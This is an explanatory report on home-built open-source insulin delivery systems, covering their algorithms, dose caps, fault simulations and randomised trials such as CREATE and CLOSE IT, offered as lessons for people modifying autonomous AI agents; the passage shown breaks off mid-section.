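# Lessons from patient-built automated insulin systems for user-modified autonomous AI

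## How home-built insulin systems work and why they are compared with AI agents

Since the mid-2010s, people with type 1 diabetes have been building their own automated insulin delivery (AID) systems. Each system connects a worn glucose sensor to an insulin pump through a program, usually on a phone, that reads the sensor and adjusts the pump around the clock. The sensor and pump are ordinary approved medical devices. The program is open source, so anyone can read, copy or change its code. Volunteers write it, most of whom have diabetes or care for someone who does. Users assemble the system themselves, and no regulator has approved it as a whole. In *The Clinician's Guide to Understanding Open-Source AID Systems*, Downs (2025) tells American diabetes educators that clinicians do not prescribe these systems but can support the patients who use them.

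### What insulin does, and how it can kill

Insulin is the hormone that lets the body's cells take glucose out of the blood. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells in the pancreas that make insulin, so the person must take it for life. With too little insulin, the body can't use the glucose building up in the blood, so it breaks down fat instead. This releases acids, and their dangerous build-up is called diabetic ketoacidosis. Before the discovery of insulin in the 1920s, everyone with the disease faced ketoacidosis or organ failure, according to Tech4Humanity Lab's *The Machine in the Loop*, a teaching case from Virginia Tech.

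Too much insulin can kill within hours. Blood glucose drops, the brain runs short of fuel, and the person becomes confused and may have a seizure or pass out. An episode counts as severe hypoglycaemia when the person needs somebody else's help, and someone asleep alone may get none. *Medicine Ignored This Insulin Problem. Hackers Solved It*, proto.life's 2018 profile of one of the movement's founders, describes a pattern known as "dead in bed", in which an otherwise healthy young adult with diabetes goes to sleep and does not wake up. Nobody has firmly established the cause, but night-time hypoglycaemia is the main suspected one.

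Most people with diabetes aim to keep their glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and researchers judge treatments largely by time in range, the share of time a person spends between those limits. Staying in range is hard because the need for insulin changes with food, exercise, illness and many other factors. OpenAPS, the project that first published a complete home-built design, called insulin "a potentially lethal drug" in its 2015 announcement and estimated that the daily work involves about 300 decisions. That estimate comes from campaigners, and O'Donnell and Quigley (2026) are more cautious. In *Transformations in Diabetes Care*, they describe dozens of potentially life-and-death decisions a day, although O'Donnell also belongs to the movement.

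Even "fast-acting" insulin also takes more than an hour to reach its peak effect, so a dose acts mostly on future glucose levels, which can't be measured in advance. A dose can't be removed once it is given. Someone who has received too much can stop further insulin and eat sugar, but has few other options at home.

### Sensor, pump and algorithm

The sensor, a continuous glucose monitor (CGM), sits just under the skin and estimates glucose from the fluid around the cells, typically every five minutes. Its readings are sometimes wrong, for example when the sensor is failing or the wearer is lying on it. The pump delivers insulin through a small tube under the skin. It supplies a steady background flow, called basal insulin, on a schedule the user has programmed, and a larger single dose, called a bolus, for a meal or to correct a high reading. With only these two devices, the user has to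 check the reading, calculate the dose and use the pump to deliver it, even if this means waking up at night.

An algorithm takes over that link. The simplest of the published ones is oref0, the original OpenAPS algorithm, which the OpenAPS developers set out step by step in a reference design. Every few minutes the program reads the newest sensor value and queries the pump for its settings and recent deliveries. From that history it works out the insulin on board, meaning insulin already delivered that has yet to act. It then forecasts where glucose will settle:

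eventual glucose = current glucose − (insulin sensitivity factor × insulin on board)

The insulin sensitivity factor is how far one unit of insulin lowers a person's glucose. Suppose a user is at 180 mg/dL, one unit lowers their glucose by 40 mg/dL, and two units have yet to act. The program forecasts 180 − 80, or 100 mg/dL, so no more insulin is needed, although a tired person looking only at the 180 might well add some.

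If the forecast is above the target range, the program raises the basal rate for the next 30 minutes, and if it is below, the program lowers the rate or stops the flow. If the forecast and the trend disagree, for instance when glucose is rising but the forecast is low, the program cancels its last change and lets the pump return to the user's schedule. It confirms that the pump has accepted each command, waits for the next reading and starts again. Because every command expires, if the phone stops working overnight, the pump finishes at most a short temporary rate and then returns to the user's schedule. Caps also limit how much insulin the program can order.

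More advanced versions correct the forecast by comparing how glucose moved over the last 15 minutes with how insulin alone should have moved it, then carrying the difference forward. An unreported meal causes such a difference.

The user still has tasks to do. In a hybrid closed loop, the user announces meals, normally by entering carbohydrates and giving a bolus, and the algorithm handles the rest. In a fully closed loop, the user does not announce meals, although Lal, Braune and colleagues (2026) note in *Fully closed-loop systems* that some people reserve the term for systems that need no input at all. Even without meal announcements, the user has to deal with exercise, changes in insulin sensitivity and broken equipment. Lal and colleagues found that, outside trials, only open-source systems running the OpenAPS algorithm offered insulin delivery without meal announcements, and no commercial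 product had clearance for it.

### From remote monitoring to a closed loop

The movement began with people who only wanted to see glucose data. In 2013 John Costik, an engineer in Rochester, New York, whose young son had type 1 diabetes, began writing software that sent the boy's sensor readings to the internet and on to Costik's smartwatch. That code became the basis of Nightscout, an open-source project for watching glucose remotely. In Pennic (2014), *Amy Tenderich, Founder of DiabetesMine Talks Why We Can't Wait*, Tenderich describes hosting a 2013 summit at Stanford University, where Howard Look, the head of the diabetes-data organisation Tidepool, led a discussion on making diabetes data easier to reach and use. The slogan "We Are Not Waiting" came out of that discussion, and #WeAreNotWaiting became the name of the whole movement. The main grievance was that manufacturers locked each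 device's data inside the device. By February 2015 more than 2,000 people were using Nightscout.

Dana Lewis, in Seattle, had a narrower complaint, that the alarm on her sensor was too quiet to wake her. She texted her family in Alabama every morning, and if no message came, they started making calls. Using Costik's code, Lewis and Scott Leibrand, a network engineer she was dating, sent her readings to a bedside laptop with a much louder alarm. They added buttons for recording how she had treated a low, and then recommendations for what to do next. The only step left to do by hand was passing the recommendation to the pump. Ben West, another developer, had worked out how to send commands from software to certain older Medtronic pumps. Lewis and Leibrand used his work to connect her sensor and pump through a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. Lewis later wrote that "it was hard to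 convince me to take it off".

Accounts differ on when the couple closed the loop. The OpenAPS announcement dates it to autumn 2013, and O'Donnell and Quigley also give 2013, while proto.life gives December 2014. The later date fits better. When the couple got engaged, almost a year before their August 2015 wedding, they promised each other to close the loop before it, so the loop must still have been open in 2014. The 2013 date probably refers to the earlier version, which only raised alarms and gave advice.

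In February 2015 they publicly launched OpenAPS, with a free design for others to build from. The first announcement described an overnight system that adjusted only basal insulin and was not meant to be "set and forget". Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, the first commercial product to combine the three parts, went on sale in June 2017. By then Lewis had been using her own system for more than two years.

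### The main systems and how many people use them

Four of the five open-source systems in circulation use the OpenAPS algorithm. OpenAPS ran on a "rig", a small, screenless computer that the user carried. In 2016 Milos Kozak, who had a family member with type 1 diabetes, started AndroidAPS (now AAPS), which put the algorithm on Android phones and worked with more pumps. iAPS, formerly FreeAPS X, brought it to the iPhone. Trio, an independent project backed by the Nightscout Foundation, also runs it on the iPhone.

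Loop, which also runs on the iPhone, is the exception. Nate Racklyeft, a software engineer at Apple with type 1 diabetes, wrote it separately in his free time, and it has its own algorithm. *A European regulatory pathway for Tidepool loop following clearance* explains that Loop forecasts glucose by adding up the expected rise from carbohydrates, the expected fall from insulin and two short-term corrections based on recent readings. The cycle is otherwise much the same.

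Because the code is public, anyone can fork a project, which means copying it and maintaining the changed copy separately. Loop and Learn (2025), a user group's newsletter, reported that a volunteer at a 2025 developers' meeting in Vancouver recalled fearing that the iAPS fork would fracture the community. The work continued, and in Nightscout Foundation's *Omnipod 5 is coming to Loop & Trio this summer* (2026), developers announced that they had a current commercial pump working with both Loop and Trio in a closed test with experienced users.

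Nobody keeps a register of users. The most reliable figure is a minimum of 3,262 people, who had reported themselves to OpenAPS through a community form by 26 March 2024, up from 725 in 2018. The project assumes the real total is larger. AndroidAPS's *Introduction to APS and AAPS*, whose system list dates from June 2023, gives approximately 10,000 users for AAPS alone but also "over 10,000" for all open-source systems together, which would mean that few people use Loop. O'Donnell and Quigley use both "over 10,000" and "tens of thousands". The best current estimate is probably the "tens of thousands globally" that Downs gave in September 2025, but Downs does not explain its basis.

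### The comparison with AI agents

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text, which lets it answer questions and write computer code. An AI agent is a language model with tools and permissions, such as access to files, a browser or an email account, so that it can act as well as answer. One example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own machines. An unsupervised control loop is any system that repeatedly senses, decides and acts with no human approving each action. Examples include a thermostat, an insulin system at night, and an agent left to work through an inbox until morning.

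People who build their own insulin systems and people who modify AI agents both combine parts that nobody approved for use together, and both let the resulting software act unsupervised. The insulin users started about a decade ago, with a drug that can kill, and they published their designs. Researchers have since run trials, and there is some record of what went wrong. *Mapping the Landscape of Do-it-Yourself Medicine* mentions an accidental overdose that preceded a US Food and Drug Administration warning. General-purpose agents have a much shorter history. If the insulin experience applies to them, it could show which precautions matter when people assemble their own.

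Home-built insulin systems work without a person approving each dose, just as an AI agent left running works without a person approving each action, but people can still monitor them. The AndroidAPS documentation compares the system to an aircraft's autopilot, which relieves the pilot of constant monitoring but does not allow the pilot to sleep through the entire flight. Users do sleep while the system runs, though, and keeping them safe overnight was the original reason for building such systems. The OpenAPS developers designed oref0 to run "completely autonomously" in the background, but they also had it upload its data whenever there was an internet connection, so that a parent or partner could check it. There are alarms as well.

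Early builders saw an important difference between software that suggests treatment and software that delivers it. Timothy Omer, who had lived with type 1 diabetes for more than 22 years, forked OpenAPS in 2015 and built a phone app that analysed his data every five minutes and suggested changes. The app was not connected to his pump, so he carried out every suggestion himself. In *Empowered citizen 'health hackers' who are not waiting*, Omer proposed sorting community projects by risk: low for displaying data, medium for automated suggestions about treatment, and high for automated delivery of medication. Under this scheme, a chatbot that answers a question about a dose is medium risk, and an agent that controls a pump is high risk.

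The most important difference here is that the classic insulin algorithms are fixed, readable code, whereas a language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, which nobody can read as rules. The OpenAPS developers state that their system has no "complicated machine learning algorithms" and uses the same arithmetic that patients and pumps already used. They describe oref0 as short enough to fit on a postcard. AAPS, as of version 3.1.0.3, had no machine learning or artificial intelligence either. Besides transparency, its documentation gives a practical reason: a user going from a stressful week to a holiday can switch to a different profile at once, whereas a learning system is likely to take longer to adapt. Tech4Humanity Lab presents the home-built systems as a case of patient-led AI, which obscures this difference, although it also describes Loop's algorithms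 as "highly structured".

That difference may not last. Some open-source versions already adjust the insulin sensitivity factor automatically from recent doses and readings, though their code remains open to inspection. At the 2025 Vancouver meeting, one developer reported progress on a new system based on machine learning. Two others were working on a simpler way for users to test their settings. Loop and Learn recommended it as "far safer than asking ChatGPT", which suggests that users were already asking ChatGPT about their settings.

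## Safety limits built into the published designs

Oref0 was new and almost untested when Lewis and Leibrand published it, and they designed it assuming it would sometimes fail. OpenAPS lists the failures they planned for, including a break in communication and a bug that keeps sending the same command. Later systems kept most of oref0's safeguards. AAPS, Loop and Trio all make the user enter a low-glucose threshold and maximum doses, as Vital (2025) explains to clinicians in *Comparisons and Basic Set-Up for Open-Source AID Systems*.

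### From a reading to a command

Each cycle uses the sensor readings, the pump's recent history and the user's own settings. The main settings are the basal schedule, the insulin sensitivity factor, the target range and how long a dose stays active.

The program calculates net insulin on board from the pump's history. It counts insulin delivered above or below the basal schedule, so stopping the flow for half an hour leaves a negative amount. Most pumps' built-in calculators count only boluses, so they omit any insulin the program has added by raising the basal rate.

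The program then checks whether glucose is already low, which by default means more than 30 mg/dL below the target range. If glucose is that low and not rising, the program orders zero insulin for 30 minutes, whatever the forecast. Otherwise, it uses its forecast to calculate the basal rate that would bring glucose to target if the pump ran at that rate for 30 minutes. The program applies the caps to this proposed rate before sending anything to the pump.

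After a meal bolus, the forecast often looks too low because the food has not yet raised glucose. For an hour or two, oref0 therefore avoids cutting basal insulin based on the forecast alone. It still cuts basal insulin if glucose drops below the threshold or falls faster than expected.

Loop and AAPS both put avoiding low glucose ahead of correcting high glucose. twiist's *Loop Algorithm*, a page from the maker of a commercial pump that runs a version of Loop, describes 72 glucose predictions covering the next six hours. Loop tries to bring this forecast into the target range without letting it fall below a glucose limit, according to LoopKit's *Algorithm Overview*. AAPS also looks at several time frames. For example, if glucose is rising now but likely to fall too low later, AAPS stops basal insulin, according to its *For Clinicians* page.

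### Caps on the dose

The strictest rule in oref0 is that it can't give boluses. Pumps limit the size of a single bolus but generally not how often boluses can follow one another, so a malfunctioning program could deliver a lethal amount through repeated boluses that are each within the limit. Repeating a basal command is much safer, because the pump is already running at that rate and the repeat only extends it slightly.

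The maximum basal rate guards against a single command that is far too large. In oref0 it is the lowest of three figures: the pump's own maximum, three times the highest rate in the user's daily schedule, and four times the rate scheduled for the current hour. The OpenAPS developers chose these limits so that the user could counteract even the worst malfunction by eating fast-acting carbohydrates, which works only if the user is awake or something wakes them.

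Maximum insulin on board guards against many acceptable doses gradually adding up to too much. It also protects users if their pump's calculator recommends a full bolus on top of insulin it hasn't counted, as it might. In OpenAPS the default is zero, so a new system can reduce insulin but can't push the total above the user's normal basal level to treat high blood glucose. Running the setup scripts again resets it to zero, according to OpenAPS's *Going beyond low glucose suspend mode*.

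oref0 responds slowly to meals because it doesn't give boluses. Its successor, oref1, gives small automatic boluses called supermicroboluses, so OpenAPS had to replace the protection that came from not bolusing. Before each supermicrobolus, the program sets the basal rate to zero for long enough to let glucose recover if the food stops being absorbed. It reads the pump's history and the level in the insulin reservoir, calculates the dose, and checks the reservoir again just before delivery in case another dose has been given. It also gives only a third of the insulin it calculates the user needs, so if two controllers dose at the same moment, the user still gets no more than two thirds.

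AAPS can deliver up to half of the insulin it calculates the user needs in one microbolus. By default, it also caps each microbolus at 30 minutes' worth of basal insulin, and no microbolus can take the user over the maximum insulin on board. The OpenAPS design turns microboluses off a few hours after a meal, so the system only adjusts basal insulin while the user sleeps. AAPS has a setting that leaves microboluses on day and night, although users must complete earlier stages before they can use microboluses, and they need a sensor that AAPS considers reliable. The setting is convenient, but it removes a safeguard when the user is least likely to notice a problem.

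For larger boluses, the main danger is a typing mistake or a wrong calculation. Loop keeps its automatic doses within the user's maximum bolus and maximum basal rate settings, according to LoopKit's *Automated Adjustments*. iAPS's *OpenAPS Main Settings* describes a limit on how much carbohydrate the user can enter at once, which catches a typing mistake before the program calculates a dose from it.

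### Lost connections, bad readings and decision logs

Temporary rates expire because even a capped rate could do harm if it ran all night. OpenAPS also requires each command to be safe even if neither the program nor the user does anything after the pump receives it. If Loop is missing any input it needs for a forecast, it lets the current temporary rate expire, which takes at most 30 minutes, according to *Basal Adjustments*, a page of Loop documentation. The user then has an ordinary pump, with nothing to cut the basal rate if glucose starts to fall.

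A false reading is harder to handle than a missing one. OpenAPS avoids relying heavily on any single value and recalculates when the next one arrives, which limits the harm from a brief error. AAPS also restricts some sensors, including the FreeStyle Libre 1, for which it blocks always-on microboluses. It does not class that sensor as reliable, because a failing one could cause the system to repeat an old value indefinitely. Noisy readings can also look like a rapid rise in glucose and lead to unnecessary insulin. When AAPS detects duplicate readings, it switches to a mode that can reduce insulin but can't add any to correct a high.

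The systems also log the reasons for their decisions. The AAPS log records which forecast and time frame led to an action, and the app graphs the forecasts. The log can help the user find a wrong setting, though it can't stop a bad dose. For example, if the program cuts insulin at three every morning because it predicts low glucose, the scheduled basal rate around that time may be too high.

### A worked example

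The numbers in this example are illustrative and not dosing advice. Suppose a user's scheduled basal rate is 1 unit an hour all day, one unit lowers their glucose by 40 mg/dL, and their target is 100 mg/dL. Their glucose is steady at 220 mg/dL, and half a unit of insulin is on board from earlier basal increases. They have set maximum insulin on board to 2 units and the pump's maximum rate to 5 units an hour.

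The program forecasts 220 − (40 × 0.5), or 200 mg/dL. That is 100 mg/dL above target, so the user needs another 2.5 units. Delivering them in half an hour would take 5 units an hour on top of the scheduled 1, so without a cap the program would propose 6 units an hour.

| Check | Calculation | Highest rate allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum insulin on board | Room for 1.5 more units in half an hour, plus the scheduled 1 unit an hour | 4 units an hour |
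| Pump's own maximum | Set on the pump | 5 units an hour |
| Three times the highest scheduled rate | 3 × 1 | 3 units an hour |
| Four times the current scheduled rate | 4 × 1 | 4 units an hour |

The lowest figure applies, so the program orders 3 units an hour for 30 minutes. The pump confirms the command, and then the phone's battery dies.

The pump can finish the half hour without the phone, running at 3 units an hour and then returning to 1 unit an hour. By then the user has received 1 unit more than scheduled, which lowers the forecast from 200 to 160 mg/dL, still above target but within range. If the user had left maximum insulin on board at the default of zero, the program would not have added any insulin.

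### Which limits the user can change

The pump ignores any command above its own maximum rate. It also limits the size of a single bolus, stores the basal schedule and ends each temporary rate on time. These protections still work if the phone fails or its software has a bug.

The other limits are in the software. Users can change the low-glucose threshold, the maximum insulin on board and the multipliers of three and four, although the AAPS documentation warns against changing the multipliers without a real need. AAPS also has fixed ceilings that depend on the type of patient. The highest basal rate is 2 units an hour for a child and 10 for an adult, and the largest bolus is 5 units for a child and 17 for an adult. But the user selects the patient type, and anyone able to edit the public code could build a version with different ceilings. AndroidAPS states that the user "is in control of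 their own safety constraints".

The documentation isn't always clear about these limits. The AAPS feature guide gives an adult limit of 12 units for maximum insulin on board in one place, but its table of fixed limits gives 22 units when microboluses are on and 7 in the older mode. Only the microbolus mode counts insulin from boluses toward the limit. A user would have to check the code to be sure which limit applies.

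### Hazard analysis and deliberate faults

The developers designed the safeguards described so far to address failures they had thought of themselves. Volunteers at ELISA, a Linux Foundation project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, have looked for other possible failures. *Analyzing Open Source Interactions in Linux Based Medical Devices* (Stewart and Smith, 2022) explains that the group chose OpenAPS because its code was public, whereas most medical device software is closed. The group used System-Theoretic Process Analysis, in which analysts map a system's control loops and examine how each command could cause harm, including by coming too late or not at all. The analysis revealed factors missing from the group's first diagrams.

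The work then stalled. *Medical Devices Working Group Update* (Stewart, 2025) reports that the group had analysed the system's interaction with its surroundings and then OpenAPS itself, and had published the results. The group had not finished a summary paper and had suspended its meetings until it found another device to study. It had also dropped a plan to list every software component, partly because it couldn't find a mentor for the work. The analysis covers the small Linux computers that early users carried, but most people now run these systems on phones.

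Simulations give a better idea of how often a fault leads to harm. In *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) connected the OpenAPS software to a simulator with 10 virtual adults. They ran 8,820 simulations, each covering about 12 hours overnight with no food or exercise. In every run they temporarily corrupted part of the controller, for example by freezing a value, setting it to zero or raising it to the maximum allowed.

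The virtual patient reached a hazardous state in 33.9% of runs. A state counted as hazardous when a standard measure of risk from high or low glucose had passed a set threshold and was still increasing. The rate ranged from 6.7% for one virtual patient to 92.4% for another. In 13.8% of the hazardous cases, glucose fell below 40 mg/dL, which counts as severe hypoglycaemia. Every run contained a deliberate fault, so these figures do not estimate how often users come to harm.

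The simulation shows that the built-in limits can't contain every fault. Faults that set the insulin rate or the glucose value to its maximum were among the most dangerous, because the extra insulin kept acting after the fault had ended. When a fault reduced insulin, the controller could make up for it later. Commands that expire give little protection against a fault that keeps renewing them. The simulation also didn't include the remedy oref0 relies on, which is for the person to wake up and eat sugar. On average, about three hours passed between the fault and the hazard, so in real life an alarm might have woken someone in time.

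In 7.1% of the hazardous runs, the hazard came before the fault. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the control algorithm, but some runs started at 200 mg/dL, which is already high risk by their own formula, so the starting conditions may explain some of these cases.

The team also built a separate monitor that checked each command against 12 readable rules before the command reached the pump. One rule forbade increasing insulin when glucose was below target and falling and too much insulin was already on board. The team set the exact thresholds for each virtual patient using data from faulty runs. If a command broke a rule, the monitor replaced it with one that stopped insulin to prevent low glucose or gave a fixed maximum to prevent high glucose.

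The rule-based monitor prevented 54% of the hazards and caused eight new ones. A machine-learning monitor based on a decision tree gave earlier warnings but prevented only 40.3% and caused 227 new hazards, because its false alarms led to unnecessary corrections. The rule-based monitor missed very few hazards and usually gave about two hours' warning, but it prevented far fewer than it detected because a pump can only stop giving insulin, not remove what it has already delivered.

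The monitor's results also depend on accurate glucose readings, which Zhou and colleagues assumed. A later paper, *KnowSafe* (2023), describes 17,640 simulated runs in which the faults included errors added to the sensor readings. Such errors also happen in approved devices. *Design and Validation of an Open-Source Closed-Loop Testbed for Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ren and Kouzel, 2022) matches its simulated faults to 30 US recall records for commercial glucose monitors and pumps. In one recall, a controller slowed down after about two months of use, and its calculator could then suggest a bolus without correctly subtracting the insulin on board.

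### Wrong settings and wrong readings

The caps depend on settings that may be wrong. If the user in the worked example had mistakenly entered a basal schedule of 2 units an hour, the cap of three times the highest scheduled rate would have risen from 3 to 6 units an hour. Losing the connection would not have corrected the error, because the pump would have returned to the same schedule. The software has no independent way to check the rate, whether it came from a doctor, the user or a language model.

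AndroidAPS can make up for some errors by reacting to later glucose readings. *In Silico Trials of an Open-Source Android-Based Artificial Pancreas* (Toffanin, 2020) tested it on virtual patients whose insulin sensitivity was up to 30% higher or lower than expected. Further tests used meal boluses that were 50% too large or too small, or 15 minutes late. The bolus errors did not affect time in range or the time spent between 54 and 70 mg/dL, and the study concluded that the system was safe and effective. Kozak, who started AndroidAPS, co-wrote the study.

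This is a much better result than Zhou and colleagues found for OpenAPS, but the two studies tested different kinds of failure. When a meal bolus is wrong, the controller still works and can respond as glucose drifts from the forecast, whereas a corrupted controller may not be able to respond.

A second simulation of AndroidAPS was less reassuring. In *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems*, Schmitzer, Strobel and colleagues (2021) ran the algorithm for two simulated days on 30 virtual patients. Median time in range was 94% for adults but 74% for children, and hypoglycaemia occurred several times, although it was generally brief. The team, which included an AndroidAPS developer, wanted to let developers test new versions quickly before people used them. They pointed out that tests of individual functions can't show how the whole algorithm will interact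 with a person's body, and that no regulator checked how the software was developed.

Simulators have limits. When Zhou, Ren and Kouzel tried to reproduce a real patient's glucose from trial records, one example matched well for about six hours and then diverged, because the simulator had no data on what the person had eaten or done. In their simulations, OpenAPS kept glucose in range 93.5% of the time, compared with 66.2% for the patients in the original trial, who used commercial equipment. Much of that gap probably exists because simulated life is simpler than real life. *Diabetes Technology* cautions that good performance in a simulator doesn't guarantee good performance in people, though simulation is useful for testing extreme situations and ruling out poor designs.

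A reading that is wrong but believable remains one of the hardest problems. One of the recalls in the 2022 study involved hydroxyurea, a cancer drug that can make a glucose monitor read too high. Suppose the user in the worked example had a true glucose of 120 mg/dL when the sensor showed 220. The half unit of insulin already on board would bring them to about 100, and the extra unit would take them down to about 60, a low they could treat with sugar if they woke up. Without the caps, the program would have added 2.5 units, which by the same arithmetic would be enough to take their glucose to zero.

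## Randomised trials of open-source insulin delivery

Randomised trials test these systems on people instead of simulated patients. Because they assign people to treatments by chance, any large difference between the groups probably comes from the treatment. Until 2022 the evidence for open-source AID was mostly anecdotes and data from everyday use, as Dinneen (2023) notes in an appraisal for *ACP Journal Club*. That year a New Zealand team published the results of CREATE, a six-month trial.

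### The CREATE trial

In *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes*, Burnside, Lewis and colleagues (2022) randomised 48 children aged 7 to 15 and 49 people aged 16 to 70. The second author is Dana Lewis of OpenAPS. They assigned 44 participants to open-source automated insulin delivery (AID) and 53 to a sensor-augmented pump, which is a glucose sensor and a pump with no automation between them. The AID group used a modified version of AndroidAPS with the standard OpenAPS algorithm, a Dexcom G6 sensor and a DANA-i pump that was not yet in commercial production.

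Earlier, non-randomised studies mostly recruited people already comfortable managing diabetes with technology, according to McDermid's *OpenAPS closed-loop algorithm improves glucose control in formal trial*. Everyone in CREATE had used a pump for at least six months, but only 6% of the children and 18% of the adults had tried any form of AID, according to MDedge's *‘DIY’ artificial pancreas systems found to be safe, effective* (2022).

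The main outcome was time in range during the last two weeks of the 24-week trial.

| Group | Time in range at the start | Time in range in the last two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source AID | 61.2% | 71.2% |
| Sensor-augmented pump | 57.7% | 54.5% |

The adjusted difference between the groups was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.2 to 18.8), or about 3 hours 21 minutes more in range each day. Even the low end of the interval is more than two hours a day. About three of the 14 points come from the control group getting slightly worse. The benefit was similar in children and adults.

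MDedge reports that 60% of the AID group spent more than 70% of their time in range, compared with 15% of the control group. Rates of hypoglycaemia were similar in both groups, and nobody had severe hypoglycaemia or diabetic ketoacidosis.

The control group limits what we can conclude from this result. Some pumps can automatically suspend insulin when glucose is heading low, but control participants who had one were required to keep that feature off, according to the trial's registry entry, ANZCTR's *Assessing efficacy and safety of Automated Insulin Delivery utilizing open source technology* (2020). CREATE therefore shows that the OpenAPS algorithm is much better than no automation, but not how it compares with a commercial AID system.

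### Device faults and the continuation phase

Most of the problems in CREATE came from the equipment. About three months in, when the team had recruited around two thirds of the participants, a fault in all the DANA-i pumps began draining their batteries within hours or days. The researchers had the pumps refurbished, delayed further recruitment until active participants had working ones, and gave AID users priority for the refurbished pumps. They also let control participants go back to their own pumps. Two people in the AID group left the trial because of connectivity problems.

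After the first 24 weeks, the control group trained on the open-source system and switched to it, and both groups then used it for another 24 weeks. Of the 94 people who entered this phase, 69 used a different pump, a preproduction YpsoPump, with the same algorithm. Across the whole study, estimated time in range was 69.1% with AID and 56.9% without it, a difference of 12.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.4 to 14.1). The type of pump made no clear difference.

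Six people withdrew during the continuation, all from the former control group. Three had hardware problems, two preferred their earlier treatment and one had skin irritation where the insulin went in. There was still no severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis.

### What zero severe events can establish

CREATE was large enough to measure time in range because every participant produces data on it all day. Severe events are much rarer, so a small trial can easily miss them.

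Suppose severe events happen independently and at a steady average rate. If that rate would produce three events over the course of a trial, the chance of seeing none at all is about 5%. So when a trial records no events, a simple rule gives the highest rate that is still plausible at the usual 95% level:

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ person-years of follow-up

In the first phase of CREATE, 44 people used open-source AID for 24 weeks, which is about 20 person-years. Dividing three by 20 gives an upper limit of 15 severe events per 100 person-years, so the data are compatible with anything from no risk to one severe event per person about every seven years.

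In a large trial of Medtronic's commercial 670G and 770G systems, AID users had about 1.8 episodes of severe hypoglycaemia per 100 person-years. The first phase of CREATE can't rule out a rate eight times as high. CREATE's control group had no severe events either, so the trial can't show whether open-source AID makes them more or less common.

Including the continuation phase brings total follow-up on AID across both phases to about 60 person-years, which lowers the upper limit on the rate of severe events to roughly 5 per 100 person-years. The next table shows the probability of seeing no events for different amounts of follow-up and true event rates.

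| True rate per 100 person-years | Chance of no events in 20 person-years | Chance of no events in 60 person-years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 30% |
| 5 | 37% | 5% |
| 10 | 14% | Under 1% |
| 15 | 5% | Under 1% |

The investigators knew about this limit. When they registered the trial, they expected up to 69 person-years of AID use across both phases, which would give a 90% chance of detecting a rate as low as 3.4 per 100 person-years. That is reasonable for severe hypoglycaemia, but not for rarer serious harms. If a software fault seriously harmed one user in a thousand each year, 60 person-years of use would have about a 6% chance of including a case.

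The calculation also assumes that everyone has the same risk. If a few people are much more prone to severe lows than the rest, a trial may not have recruited any of them, in which case the true upper limit on risk is higher than the calculated one.

### CLOSE IT and unannounced meals

The CLOSE IT trial tested what happens when users stop announcing their meals. Its registry entry, ANZCTR's *Randomised controlled trial investigating the safety and efficacy of an open source* (2022), lists a target of 75 adults at sites in Melbourne and Christchurch, and the trial randomised 73.

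*Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement* (Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which all participants first used AndroidAPS as a hybrid loop for 12 weeks. For the next 12 weeks, 36 people stopped announcing meals and 37 kept announcing them. Time in range went from 69% to 66% in the group that stopped and from 70% to 69% in the other group. The adjusted difference was −2.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.2 to 1.7).

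CLOSE IT was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that giving up meal announcements wasn't worse by more than a set margin. The investigators set the margin at 7 percentage points, the largest loss they considered clinically acceptable. The lower limit of the confidence interval was −6.2, so the trial showed non-inferiority, but it can't exclude a loss of 6.2 points, which is about an hour and a half a day. The conclusion also depends on the choice of margin. The investigators planned to count how many participants lost more than 5 points, and with a margin of 5 the trial would have failed to show non-inferiority.

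The Baker Heart and Diabetes Institute, which ran the trial, announced that the system had succeeded in "eliminating manual insulin dosing and improving glycaemic control". The randomised comparison doesn't support the claim of improved control, because people who stopped announcing meals did about as well as people who continued, or slightly worse.

People who stopped announcing meals found the system easier to live with. In a questionnaire, they rated its usability at an average of 85 out of 100, compared with 75 in the other group, according to *Psychosocial impacts of cessation of meal announcement in a randomised controlled trial*. In interviews, ten people who had stopped announcing meals described less mental effort and more freedom over when and what to eat, but also higher glucose after meals and what they felt was weight gain.

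There is less evidence on safety. The investigators' conference abstract, *Closed Loop Open SourcE In Type 1 diabetes trial (CLOSE IT)*, reports no significant difference in time spent below range and concludes that the system was non-inferior on safety. Neither that abstract nor the abstract of the main paper gives a count of severe events. Even a count of zero could not rule out a rate of up to around 36 severe events per 100 person-years, because following 36 people for 12 weeks yields only about 8 person-years of data.

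The trial also excluded anyone with severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis in the previous three months, and these are probably the people most likely to have another episode. As a manual backup, the protocol told participants who had stopped announcing meals to give themselves a bolus if their glucose stayed above 270 mg/dL for more than an hour or if high glucose made them feel unwell.

Two follow-up studies used the same system. In the first, *Insulin aspart compared with faster aspart in fully closed loop insulin pump*, 20 adults who weren't announcing meals switched to a faster insulin for four weeks. Time in range was 68%, compared with 65% on the standard insulin, a difference that could be due to chance, and nobody had a severe event. The second is a 12-month extension with no control group, registered with ANZCTR as *Safety and efficacy of the Android Artificial System (AAPS) with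 advanced bolus-free* (2024). It aimed to enrol 38 people and finish collecting data by the end of January 2026. A year of use by 38 people would add more follow-up than the whole first phase of CREATE.

### Smaller trials

Three smaller trials had similar results. Nanayakkara and colleagues gave 20 adults AndroidAPS for four weeks in a crossover trial, in which each person tries both treatments in turn. In a commentary on that trial, *Analysis of “Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System”*, Wilkinson and de Bock (2023) judged the results similar to those of commercial systems and saw no safety concerns. This comparison is indirect because nobody in the trial used a commercial system.

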